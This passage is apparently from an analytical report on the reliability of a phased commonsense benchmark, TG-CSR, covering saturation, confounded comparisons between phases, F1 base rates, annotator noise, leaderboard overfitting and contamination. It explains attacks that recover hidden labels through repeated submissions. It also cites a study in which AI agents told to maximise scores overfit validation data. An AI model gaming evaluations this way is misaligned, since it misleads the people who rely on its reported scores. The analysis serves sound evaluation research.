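1. Take the square root of the number of test questions, n, to get an "effective" size of √n.
2. Estimate the standard error of each model's score s as √(s(1 − s)/√n).
3. Combine the errors of the first and fifth models into a standard error for the difference between them, SE.
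4. Divide the actual difference by SE to get R, and calculate the index as exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models are tied, and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on a test of 10,000 questions. The effective size is 100, so SE is about 4.6 percentage points, R is 0.87 and the index is 0.47, which counts as moderate saturation. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, SE would be about 0.46 points, R would be 8.7 and the index would be practically zero. By ordinary statistics, a four-point lead on so many questions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

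Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the results. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks came out in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

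By their preferred version of the index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Some of the 29 may only have stagnated, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling rather than the maximum possible score. A benchmark where five models are stuck at 40% therefore looks as saturated as one where five models score 95%.

The index also makes small tests look saturated very easily. A test with 173 questions, the size of TG-CSR's phase 1 test set, would count as highly saturated if five models scored around 80% and were all within about nine percentage points of one another.

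The study's results on design choices were:

- Benchmarks curated by experts were more resistant to saturation.
- Benchmarks with more test questions had lower saturation, including in an analysis that considered several properties together.
- Older benchmarks were more often saturated. The share rose from 42.9% of those up to two years old to 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend in this comparison was not statistically significant.
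- Keeping the test data private made little difference, and neither did asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice.

The result on expert curation is the most relevant to TG-CSR, whose organisers wrote and classified their questions by hand. But Akhtar and colleagues warn that differences in age may distort their comparisons between benchmarks made in different ways. If expert-written benchmarks tend to be newer, models have had less time to reach high scores on them.

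Part of the benefit of a large test set comes from how the index is calculated. More questions make SE smaller, so the same gap between two models produces a lower index. The lower index reflects a real gain in precision, but it does not mean that large tests are harder for models to master.

The result on private tests is weak evidence that secrecy does not matter, because only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half the benchmarks in each group were saturated, the saturation rates of public and private benchmarks would have to differ by about 37 percentage points to stand out from chance. Secrecy could slow saturation considerably without the study detecting it.

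Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses, none of which was about the amount of training data. Many of the benchmarks that developers now report have little or no training data of their own, and almost half of the 60 benchmarks were still saturated by this measure.

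## Can scores from different phases be compared?

A lower score in a later phase does not show that the missing training data caused the drop. TG-CSR's plan changed the topic and the size of the test set along with the training data, so Santos and colleagues could not have told whether a system scored lower because it had fewer training examples or because it was worse at the new topic.

### One fall, several possible causes

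Suppose researchers test one system on an invented benchmark with every combination of two topics and two training sets:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 training examples | 80 | 72 |
| 40 training examples | 78 | 70 |

Cutting the training set from 81 examples to 40 lowers the score by 2 points on either topic, and moving from topic 1 to topic 2 lowers it by 8 points with either training set. But the two phases produce scores for only two of the four combinations of topic and training set, 80 for topic 1 with 81 examples and 70 for topic 2 with 40. Readers see a fall of 10 points and may well attribute it to the smaller training set.

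Now suppose that the system had scored 72 on topic 1 with 40 examples and 78 on topic 2 with 81. The smaller training set would then lower the score by 8 points and the change of topic by 2, but the published scores would still be 80 and 70. The two effects also need not add up. If both unpublished scores were 79, each change alone would lower the score by 1 point, but the two together would lower it by 10. This could happen if a system needs many examples only when the topic is unfamiliar.

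An entrant could get a third score without any new labels by retraining the phase 1 system on a random 40 of its 81 examples and testing it on topic 1 again. In the table, that score is 78, so 2 points of the 10-point difference come from the smaller training set and 8 from the change of topic.

The larger test set matters less, because it should not change a score on average if the added questions resemble the rest.

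The same problem affects published comparisons. *LowResourceEval-2019* (Klyachko, Sorokin and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 competition in which systems labelled the grammatical features of words. Average accuracy was 82% on nine text collections of 4,000 to 20,000 words, but 25% on nine others with fewer than 1,000 words. Some of the 57-point gap may come from differences in the collections' languages and texts rather than their size.

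### F1 and the share of "yes" answers

TG-CSR's scoring rule creates a further difficulty, because a system's F1 tends to rise when more of the pairs in a test are correct.

A reviewer of Santos and colleagues' submission to the *Semantic Web* journal pointed out that it did not report the distribution of correct answers. The random baseline of 35% may indicate this distribution, although the organisers explained only that they had calculated the baseline from the number of test questions. If the baseline represents a fair coin and p is the share of correct pairs, the coin has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of p, so its F1 is p / (p + 0.5). This equals 0.35 when p is about 0.27. A program that always answers "yes" would then have an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), or about 42%.

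That figure depends on how often the random system is assumed to say "yes". If it said "yes" exactly as often as "yes" was correct, its F1 would equal p, the share of correct pairs. That share would then be 35%, and always answering "yes" would score 52%. The earlier estimate of 46%, based on the annotators' individual labels, lies between the two. On any of these estimates, T0++ beats a program that always answers "yes", while the three entries on CodaLab's leaderboard do not.

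The annotators' labels also give estimates for the other topics. The last column of this table shows the F1 of a hypothetical system that accepts 70% of the correct pairs and 15% of the incorrect ones on every topic.

| Topic | Share of "yes" labels | F1 for always "yes" | F1 for the invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacationing abroad | 30% | 46% | 68% |
| Bad weather | 37% | 54% | 71% |
| Camping vacation | 34% | 51% | 70% |
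| Dental cleaning | 39% | 56% | 72% |

Between Chloe's holiday and the dental cleaning, the program that always says "yes" gains 10 points and the invented system gains 4, although neither has improved. A real loss of 4 points from removing the training data could therefore go unnoticed.

Another of the journal's reviewers asked for precision and recall alongside F1. That would help, but precision also depends on the share of correct pairs. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct pairs that a system accepts and the share of incorrect pairs that it rejects. On this measure, the invented system gets 77.5% on every topic, and always answering "yes" gets 50%. Organisers could also keep F1 and choose the pairs so that every test set has the same share of correct pairs.

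### How reliable are the answer keys?

Comparing scores between phases also assumes that the answer keys are equally reliable. Kejriwal and colleagues tested this in their noise audit, which measured how much people's judgements vary when they should agree. The audit covers the six annotators' labels for 2,379 prompts (1,192 question-answer pairs and 1,187 true/false statements).

One of their measures, level noise, captures how much more readily some annotators answer "yes" than others. It is the standard deviation of each annotator's share of "yes" answers. The table gives it in percentage points and, in the last column, shows how often two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about a question-answer pair, a figure derived from the variances in the audit.

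| Topic | Level noise, question-answer pairs | Level noise, true/false | Two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacationing abroad | 3.5 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Bad weather | 16.2 | 5.1 | 18% |
| Camping vacation | 6.4 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Dental cleaning | 6.6 | 2.4 | 19% |

Kejriwal and colleagues saw no meaningful differences between the topics, but the level noise for bad weather was more than four times that for Chloe's holiday. Most of this difference disappeared with the true/false statements, so the annotators probably disagreed more about what counts as a "good fit" than about the weather. Taking the majority label evens out some of the disagreement, but six other people might have produced a key with a noticeably different share of "yes" answers, which would also change F1 scores.

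When Kejriwal and colleagues scored each annotator against the majority answer of the other five, noise changed their estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases. This probably overstates the effect of the answer key, because the person being tested also changed each time. They report margins of error of 3 to 5 points for most of the human scores, but sampling error alone would produce margins of about that size on tests this small.

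Their experiment with ChatGPT better isolates the effect of the answer key. They had ChatGPT judge whether each of 300 sentences from ComVE, the older commonsense test, was plausible. They then scored its answers twice, once against the majority view of five crowdworkers and once against ComVE's original key.

| Sentences on which | Accuracy with the crowdworkers' key | Accuracy with the original key |
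|---|---|---|
| All five workers agreed | 95% | 95% |
| One disagreed | 90% | 86% |
| Two disagreed | 70% | 76% |

Switching keys changed ChatGPT's accuracy by 4 points in one group and by 6 points in the opposite direction in another. Across the 2,000 ComVE sentences that the crowdworkers labelled, these changes would nearly cancel out, leaving overall accuracy at about 90.6% under one key and 90.4% under the other.

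The mix of questions matters more. With either answer key, ChatGPT scored at least 19 points lower on the most disputed sentences than on the undisputed ones, so scores would probably be lower in a phase with more disputed questions. In TG-CSR, annotators disagreed most about dental cleaning, the last topic on the organisers' list, so scores might have fallen on that topic even if the amount of training data had stayed the same.

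### One baseline in two years

*Findings of the Third Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Dohnalová and colleagues, 2024) warns that results from different years of the competition are "not directly comparable". In coreference resolution, a system finds the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Chloe" and "she". For 2024, the organisers added four datasets and revised many of the others. They also made the task harder. Many languages let speakers omit pronouns, and systems now had to work out where the omitted pronouns belonged instead of being given their positions.

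The organisers ran almost the same baseline system in both years. In 2024, they also ran it with the positions of the omitted pronouns supplied, as they had been in 2023.

| System | 2023 | 2024, positions supplied | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.0 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| Winner | 74.9 | – | 73.9 |

The winner's score fell by a point, but its lead over the baseline grew from 31% of the baseline's score to 39%. Part of that growth comes from the baseline's own drop, since the same lead is a larger percentage of a lower score. But the lead also grew in points, from 17.9 to 20.7, which suggests that the best systems had improved.

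The middle column helps explain why the baseline did worse. The baseline lost about 2.4 points when the data changed and another 1.4 when it had to find the omitted pronouns itself.

The scores for individual datasets show that the older data had not become harder. The four new datasets pulled the overall average down, because the baseline averaged only 37 on them. On the 17 datasets used in both years, with positions supplied, its average rose from 57.0 to 58.8. Almost all of that rise came from one Turkish dataset, where the score jumped from 22.8 to 51.2, while the average on the other 16 went from 59.1 to 59.2. Novák and colleagues attribute the Turkish increase to corrections in the data and possibly to new annotations of omitted pronouns.

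### Anchor questions and reruns

Those shared datasets served the same purpose as anchor questions in exams. When different groups of students take two versions of a test, the exam board puts some of the same questions in both so that it can measure how the groups differ and compare the versions.

Suppose the systems in phase 1 average 70% on both the anchors and the other questions. In phase 2, new systems average 76% on the same anchors and 66% on the new questions. The phase 2 systems are about 6 points better on the anchors, so the new questions are roughly 10 points harder. Without the anchors, readers would see only a 4-point drop and might conclude that systems had got worse.

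Anchor questions, which are repeated across phases, cannot show whether the new questions are harder because of their topic or because entrants had fewer training examples. The organisers also have to keep the anchors' answers secret for the whole series. In TG-CSR, each anchor would have needed its original background story, so a phase about dental cleaning would have included some questions about Chloe's holiday.

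If the organisers keep the systems from phase 1, they can rerun them on the new questions. They can also retrain them on different amounts of data, which would fill in the missing scores in a table like the one at the start of this section. But TG-CSR's entrants uploaded only their predictions, and the organisers would have needed code or trained models to rerun the systems. Even then, they couldn't rerun a system that relies on a commercial model if the model's owners withdrew it between phases.

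Santos and colleagues planned to measure human performance again before releasing the zero-shot questions. People do not need the training set, so a lower human score would suggest that the new topic was harder or its answers less clear. However, a topic can be harder for a language model without being harder for people.

### Several training sizes with one test

The clearest way to measure the effect of training data is to change only the training data. The researchers behind *WinoGrande* (2019) did this with a commonsense test in which a system fills a blank with one of two options. In one example, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the system has to choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. There are five training sets, and all use the same 1,767 test questions. RoBERTa's accuracy rose steadily:

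| Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

Guessing gives 50%, and people scored 94%.

WinoGrande's leaderboard combines the five results into one number, the area under the learning curve. Each training set is about four times as large as the one before, so the five are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Published areas match this formula, where a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies from the smallest training set to the largest:

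area = (a₁/2 + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅/2) / 4

For RoBERTa's results above, the area is 66.4.

*UnifiedQA* (2020) includes learning curves for T5 and UnifiedQA that cross. T5 is a language model, and UnifiedQA is a version of it that had already been trained on question-answering datasets in several formats. Both were then trained on WinoGrande's training set.

| System | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 | 40,938 | Area |
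|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.6 | 79.8 | 86.4 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 78.8 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 | 85.7 |

UnifiedQA scores higher than T5 with the three smaller training sets but lower with the two larger ones. UnifiedQA leads slightly on area, but that single figure doesn't show the reversal, so it is best to publish all five scores as well.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. WinoGrande used an automatic filter to remove questions with annotation artefacts and built its test only from questions that passed, but kept the rejected questions as extra training data. RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 training questions that had passed the filter, but scored 74.7% when trained on the 10,234 questions in the table. Organisers who want to measure the effect of quantity should therefore make each smaller training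 set a random sample of the larger one.

Evaluators should also keep the same method of reading a model's answers. *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (2020) reports results for a version of T5 that judged each of the two completed sentences "true" or "false". When the model gave the same word for both, the simpler method picked the first option. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the words instead raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5% with the largest training set, from 67.6% to 72.3% with 160 examples, and from 47.7% to 56.6% with none. If organisers switched methods partway through a series, they could hide much of the loss from removing the training data.

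Many evaluators no longer use the five training sets. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that researchers often use WinoGrande's public validation set because the test answers are hidden. It lists a single accuracy figure for each recent language model, such as 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt. A single score doesn't show how much a model gains from more data.

Competitions on word forms have varied both the language and the amount of training data. *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes a task in which systems had to turn a word's dictionary form into a particular inflected form, such as a past tense. The organisers offered large, medium and small training sets in 52 languages. *The CoNLL–SIGMORPHON 2018 Shared Task* (2018) gives the usual sizes as 10,000, 1,000 and 100 word forms, with one test set per language. This design is a much larger version of the two-by-two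 table, with languages in place of topics, so researchers can separate the effect of the language from that of the training size. Some cells are missing because some languages had too little data. Mapudungun, for example, had only a medium set of 602 forms and a small one of 100.

The DCASE 2024 challenge used a similar method for sound. Entrants trained systems on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training recordings to recognise scenes such as a park or a metro station, and the organisers tested every version on the same new recordings.

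TG-CSR's organisers could have measured the effect of training size within phase 1, without waiting for another topic, by keeping the same 173 test questions and using training sets of 81, 40, 20 and no pairs. But once they had published all 81 labels, they would have had to trust entrants to use only 20 of them, or train the systems themselves.

### Measuring the data a system needs

Organisers can measure how much data a system needs to reach a given score, rather than how well it does with a given amount of data. HappyFaces, an image benchmark from the company Aligned AI, does this. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled training images, the word always matches the face, so a system cannot tell from the labels whether the task is to read the word or recognise the expression.

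The method under test also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must use them to build two classifiers, one for faces and one for words. Only these conflicting images show that the face and the word can differ. The main score is the smallest share of conflicting images in the unlabelled set at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate on new images, half of which conflict. Aligned AI reported that its own method reached this accuracy with a share of 10%. A second score averages accuracy over shares from 0% to 30%, much like WinoGrande's area under the curve.

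A phased benchmark could report how many labelled examples a system needs to reach a fixed score. On WinoGrande, T5 passes 75% with the smallest training set, 160 examples, while RoBERTa needs the largest, which is 256 times the size. These counts are more useful to a builder estimating the cost of collecting labels than a difference in area under the learning curve would be.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark. At 75%, T5 and UnifiedQA tie because both pass with 160 examples. At 90%, T5 passes with 10,234 examples and UnifiedQA does not pass. If several current models reach the pass mark with no labelled examples, they all get a result of zero, so the measure cannot rank them.

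## How can a leaderboard be overfitted across phases?

CodaLab used the hidden labels of the 173 test pairs to compute every F1 score it returned to TG-CSR entrants. Leaderboard overfitting is a rise in score that comes from this kind of repeated feedback and does not carry over to new questions. It can happen without cheating, because a team that uploads the results of ten prompts and keeps the prompt with the best score has used the hidden labels to choose it.

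### From scores to answers

An entrant who wanted to cheat could recover TG-CSR's whole answer key in 173 submissions, unless the organisers limited uploads. In each submission, the entrant would label a different pair "yes" and the other 172 "no". The F1 score would be above zero only if "yes" was correct for that pair.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack that needs no knowledge of the questions. The entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list matches, by luck, slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

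On 173 questions, the lists kept would be right about 53% of the time on average. After 100 submissions, about 50 lists would be kept, and their majority vote should score about 67%. After 400 submissions, the vote should score about 80%. On new questions, the same method would be right half the time.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The attacker's leaderboard score improved rapidly with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

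### Luck on 173 questions

Honest entrants benefit from luck too, especially on a small test. For a system with 80% accuracy, the standard error on 173 independent questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 173), or 3.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. TG-CSR's F1 is even noisier, because it depends mostly on the minority of pairs for which "yes" is correct. The invented system from the previous section has an accuracy of about 80% on Chloe's topic, but its F1 is 68% with a margin of about 10 points.

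These margins apply to a single submission. If an entrant makes k submissions and reports the best, the expected score is higher even if none of the systems is any good. For coin-flip answers on n questions, the best of k submissions can be expected to exceed 50% by at most:

√(ln k / (2n))

With k = 100 and n = 173, this bound is about 11.5 points, slightly higher than the expected gain of about 9.5 points from a normal approximation. With 10,000 questions, the bound falls to 1.5 points.

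An entrant who picks the best of several real submissions usually gains less from luck than one who picks the best of several sets of coin flips. Twenty versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance.

But the margins are too narrow for TG-CSR, because its pairs are not independent. A single error about how long Chloe wants to spend outside her hotel may cause a model to get several of that question's ten or so pairs wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The 173 pairs are then equivalent to about 62 independent ones, and the margin at 80% accuracy grows from 6 points to 10. The pairs in a category also share candidate answers, which could widen the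 margin further.

### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. Their mechanism, the Ladder, uses a fixed step size, such as 0.03, and works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The server computes the error of a new submission on the hidden labels.
2. It compares this with the best error published so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than the step size, the server publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
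4. Otherwise, the server publishes the old best error again.

If the server announces an improvement only when the error falls by at least 0.03, an entrant whose score goes from 80% to 81% learns only that the new version was not clearly better. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the server can announce an improvement at most about 33 times, however many submissions it receives. This limits how much entrants can learn about the labels.

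Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose that, out of 173 questions, the new submission alone is right on 20 and the previous best alone is right on 10. The improvement is 5.8 points, which exceeds the threshold of about 3.1, so the server publishes the new score. If the split is 17 to 13, the improvement is only 2.3 points and the old score stays.

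With the fixed-step version, the error of the published best score grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test questions. Under the majority-vote attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows as √(k/n), which increases much faster with k. But the guarantee is of little use on a very small test. For 100 submissions and 173 questions, the expression equals 0.38 before any constant factor, which would allow an error of 38 points.

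Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The self-adjusting Ladder holds back small improvements, yet it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant.

The Ladder is weaker if one person enters under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

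### How much overfitting happened in practice?

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. These drops looked like the result of years of tuning to the old images.

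If overfitting had caused the drop in accuracy on the new tests, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because they had benefited from more tuning on the old tests. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the best model's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was unlikely to explain the drop.

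Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because their public and final test sets are usually random portions of the same data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 of these competitions. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, any overfitting typically affected accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps between scores on the two test sets. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. In three others, the public or final test set had only 90, 100 or 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they came from recordings of just seven people, which made the effective sample far smaller. The same happens in TG-CSR when many pairs share a question. Roelofs and colleagues did not treat these gaps as proof of overfitting, because scores on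 tiny test sets vary a lot anyway, but they suggested using at least 10,000 test examples as protection, and TG-CSR's first phase had fewer than 200.

In a more recent experiment on tasks closer to TG-CSR's, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets, three of them small language datasets. They chose settings either on a validation set or directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set gave a real but usually small advantage. On the language datasets, three candidate settings were enough to detect it, compared with about 15 on CIFAR-10. When every team tuned on the test set, the ranking hardly changed. A leaderboard can therefore rank systems correctly while overstating all their scores, which is a problem for a phased benchmark meant to measure how far scores fall.

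Blum and Hardt suggested that honest reuse does so little damage partly because researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that developed models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when other agents had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the score at all costs, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

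Bertran and colleagues use a formula that gives an upper bound on the error of such a search. After 50 attempts and seven improvements, the bound is 4.7 points on 5,000 questions and 25 points on 173 questions.

Detailed feedback also makes overfitting easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack sent each question to one of two models according to random rules, then took a majority vote among the rules that had done well. When the attacker saw scores for individual tasks, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. Most of these attacks took 32,768 submissions, so they show what is possible rather than what developers normally do. Still, TG-CSR's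 organisers wanted to know how models did in each of nine categories, and publishing nine scores after every upload would have leaked more information than the single F1 did.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Commercial developers have stronger incentives to overfit a leaderboard than most Kaggle entrants. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

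To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but the advantage comes from choosing the higher of two noisy ratings. With margins of about 21 points, as in this test, choosing the higher-rated of two identical models would be expected to add about 6 points to the rating, and choosing the highest-rated of 27 would add about 21.

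The size of the advantage depends on how many votes each version receives and how much the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures came from an arbitrarily chosen spread, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that testing helps companies find models that really are better. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be useful, but want to limit the number of versions and have every score published permanently.

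Arena's best argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and soon correct a score that was high by luck. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the model's rating as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. A new phase with new questions would correct a lucky score in the same way.

A model can also gain an advantage by learning what Arena's visitors ask and prefer, and new votes do not remove it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. But the experiment shows that a model can adapt to a type of test and keep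 the benefit when the questions change.

### What survives a change of questions

Anything a team learned about particular answers in TG-CSR's first phase would be useless in the second, provided those answers gave no hints about the new ones. For example, knowing whether Chloe should spend two hours outside her hotel doesn't help a team answer questions about hurricane warnings.

Overfitting to the phase 1 leaderboard could distort the comparison between phases. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a system in phase 1, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and luck moves each version's score independently by about 2 points. The best will score about 74%. If the team enters that version in phase 2 and the new questions are equally hard, its expected score is 70%. Readers would see a 4-point fall and might blame the smaller training set, although the phase 1 score was higher only by chance.

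The team could reuse what it learned about the benchmark in general, because the organisers planned to keep the same format and nine categories in every phase. A prompt that made a model less reluctant to answer "yes" in phase 1 would probably still help in phase 4, as would a cutoff adjusted to the annotators' idea of a "good fit". Such choices work on new questions, so they are not overfitted to phase 1's, but they improve the score on TG-CSR without improving the model's common sense. A team could make them using hundreds of labelled examples and leaderboard scores from earlier phases before entering a phase called "zero-shot".

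Shrinking the training data with each release also gives teams more reason to tune on the leaderboard. The table shows the standard error for a system with 80% accuracy on the invented benchmark from the start of this report, assuming independent questions.

| Phase | Development examples | Standard error on the development set | Test questions | Standard error on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
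| 1 | 40 | 6.3 points | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 20 | 8.9 points | 160 | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 10 | 12.6 points | 190 | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 0 | – | 220 | 2.7 points |

In phase 1, the development set is a reasonable guide, and teams can use it freely. By phase 3, a leaderboard score is more than four times as precise as a development set score, and in phase 4 it is the only feedback on the new topic. The larger test set makes scores harder to inflate by luck, but a team that tunes its system over 50 uploads in phase 4 is no longer doing zero-shot evaluation in any useful sense.

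### Few-shot scores that depended on many examples

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured how much this kind of hidden tuning had helped. Researchers often reported results from a handful of examples after using a much larger labelled set to choose the prompt or training settings, which Perez and colleagues call "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, researchers also make those choices using only the same few examples.

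They tested nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on recalling facts such as a person's birthplace. For each of 41 types of fact, they had about 12 possible prompts and five labelled examples. They chose a prompt either by cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example after seeing the other four, or by how well the model predicted each example from the ones before it.

Prompts chosen in these ways were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompt that did best on held-out examples. These methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help the models that were affordable to test.

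Training settings were just as hard to choose. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, fine-tuned a model on 32 examples from each SuperGLUE task. Its average score was 77.2 with the best of 16 combinations of settings and 73.0 with those chosen by cross-validation. A random choice would have been expected to score 73.9. Perez and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that choosing settings reliably better than at random would take several thousand examples. TG-CSR supplied 77 development examples in its first phase and planned to supply fewer in later phases.

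Some of the gap is probably luck. In the ADAPET experiment, Perez and colleagues chose the best settings on the same examples they used to report the score, so the 77.2 is the best of several noisy results. The models are also old, and the problem persists in newer ones, though they may be less sensitive to wording. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven more recent models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They found that the winning prompt's score could overstate performance, and that reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

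Zero-shot results can depend on labelled data in the same way. Perez and colleagues examined the published code of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, and found that its developers had tuned its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported a 5% gain from prompt tuning alone, but they called the results zero-shot because they had not trained the model itself on those labels.

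Perez and colleagues put methods that learn from other, related datasets in a third group and warn against comparing them directly with true few-shot learning. A team that trained on the earlier topics before entering the last phase of a phased benchmark would belong to this group. Perez and colleagues also recommend that future benchmarks keep large test sets private and release only a few labels. TG-CSR's plan was close to this, except that its test sets were small. They also want researchers to count every example used to make any choice and to report how many times they ran the test, ideally once.

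### Protecting the last phase

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that organisers of a series prepare several test sets and turn the old one into a validation set after each round. In a series whose training data shrinks with each release, this would undo part of the reduction. For example, publishing the labels of TG-CSR's 173 phase 1 test pairs would have given phase 2 entrants more labelled data than phase 1 entrants had, though on a different topic.

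A Kaggle-style split of the test into public and final halves would leave only 112 of the 224 dental cleaning pairs for the final ranking. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the final score would be at least 7 points, and more after accounting for shared questions.

For a test this small, it would be better to accept one submission per team in the last phase and show no scores until the phase closes. Teams could still use what they had learned in earlier phases but could not tune on the new questions, and the organisers could use all 224 pairs for the final score. The organisers would also need to stop teams from entering under several names.

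## How does contamination pass from one phase to the next?

Limiting each team to one submission in the last phase would stop teams from tuning on the new questions, but would not help if those questions or their answers were already in a model's training data. TG-CSR was well protected against this at first, because its organisers had written the questions for all four topics by the time phase 1 opened and could keep three topics private while entrants worked on the first. That protection ended for any model trained after the organisers released the benchmark openly in 2023. Benchmark material can also reach a model in less obvious ways, sometimes before a phase opens.

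### Labelled examples from an earlier phase

Phase 1 gave entrants 158 labelled pairs. They had to register on CodaLab and wait for approval before downloading the files, which would keep out an ordinary web crawler. But an entrant could easily have uploaded the files to a public repository along with their code. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that copies of new benchmarks quickly appear in repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds blog posts, teaching materials and the question-and-answer collections that developers use for fine-tuning to this list.

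Papers about a benchmark can also leak its questions. Santos and colleagues printed a question about Chloe's emotions with ten candidate answers and shaded the correct ones green. A crawler that saves only text would collect the question without the shading that marks the correct answers.

The phase 1 labels do not contain the answers to any later questions, but they would give a model practice with the benchmark's format and its annotators' standards. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) calls this domain-level contamination and gives the example of training on one random half of a benchmark and testing on the other. TG-CSR's phases have less in common than two random halves, because each phase has a different topic.

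### Questions sent to a model's owner

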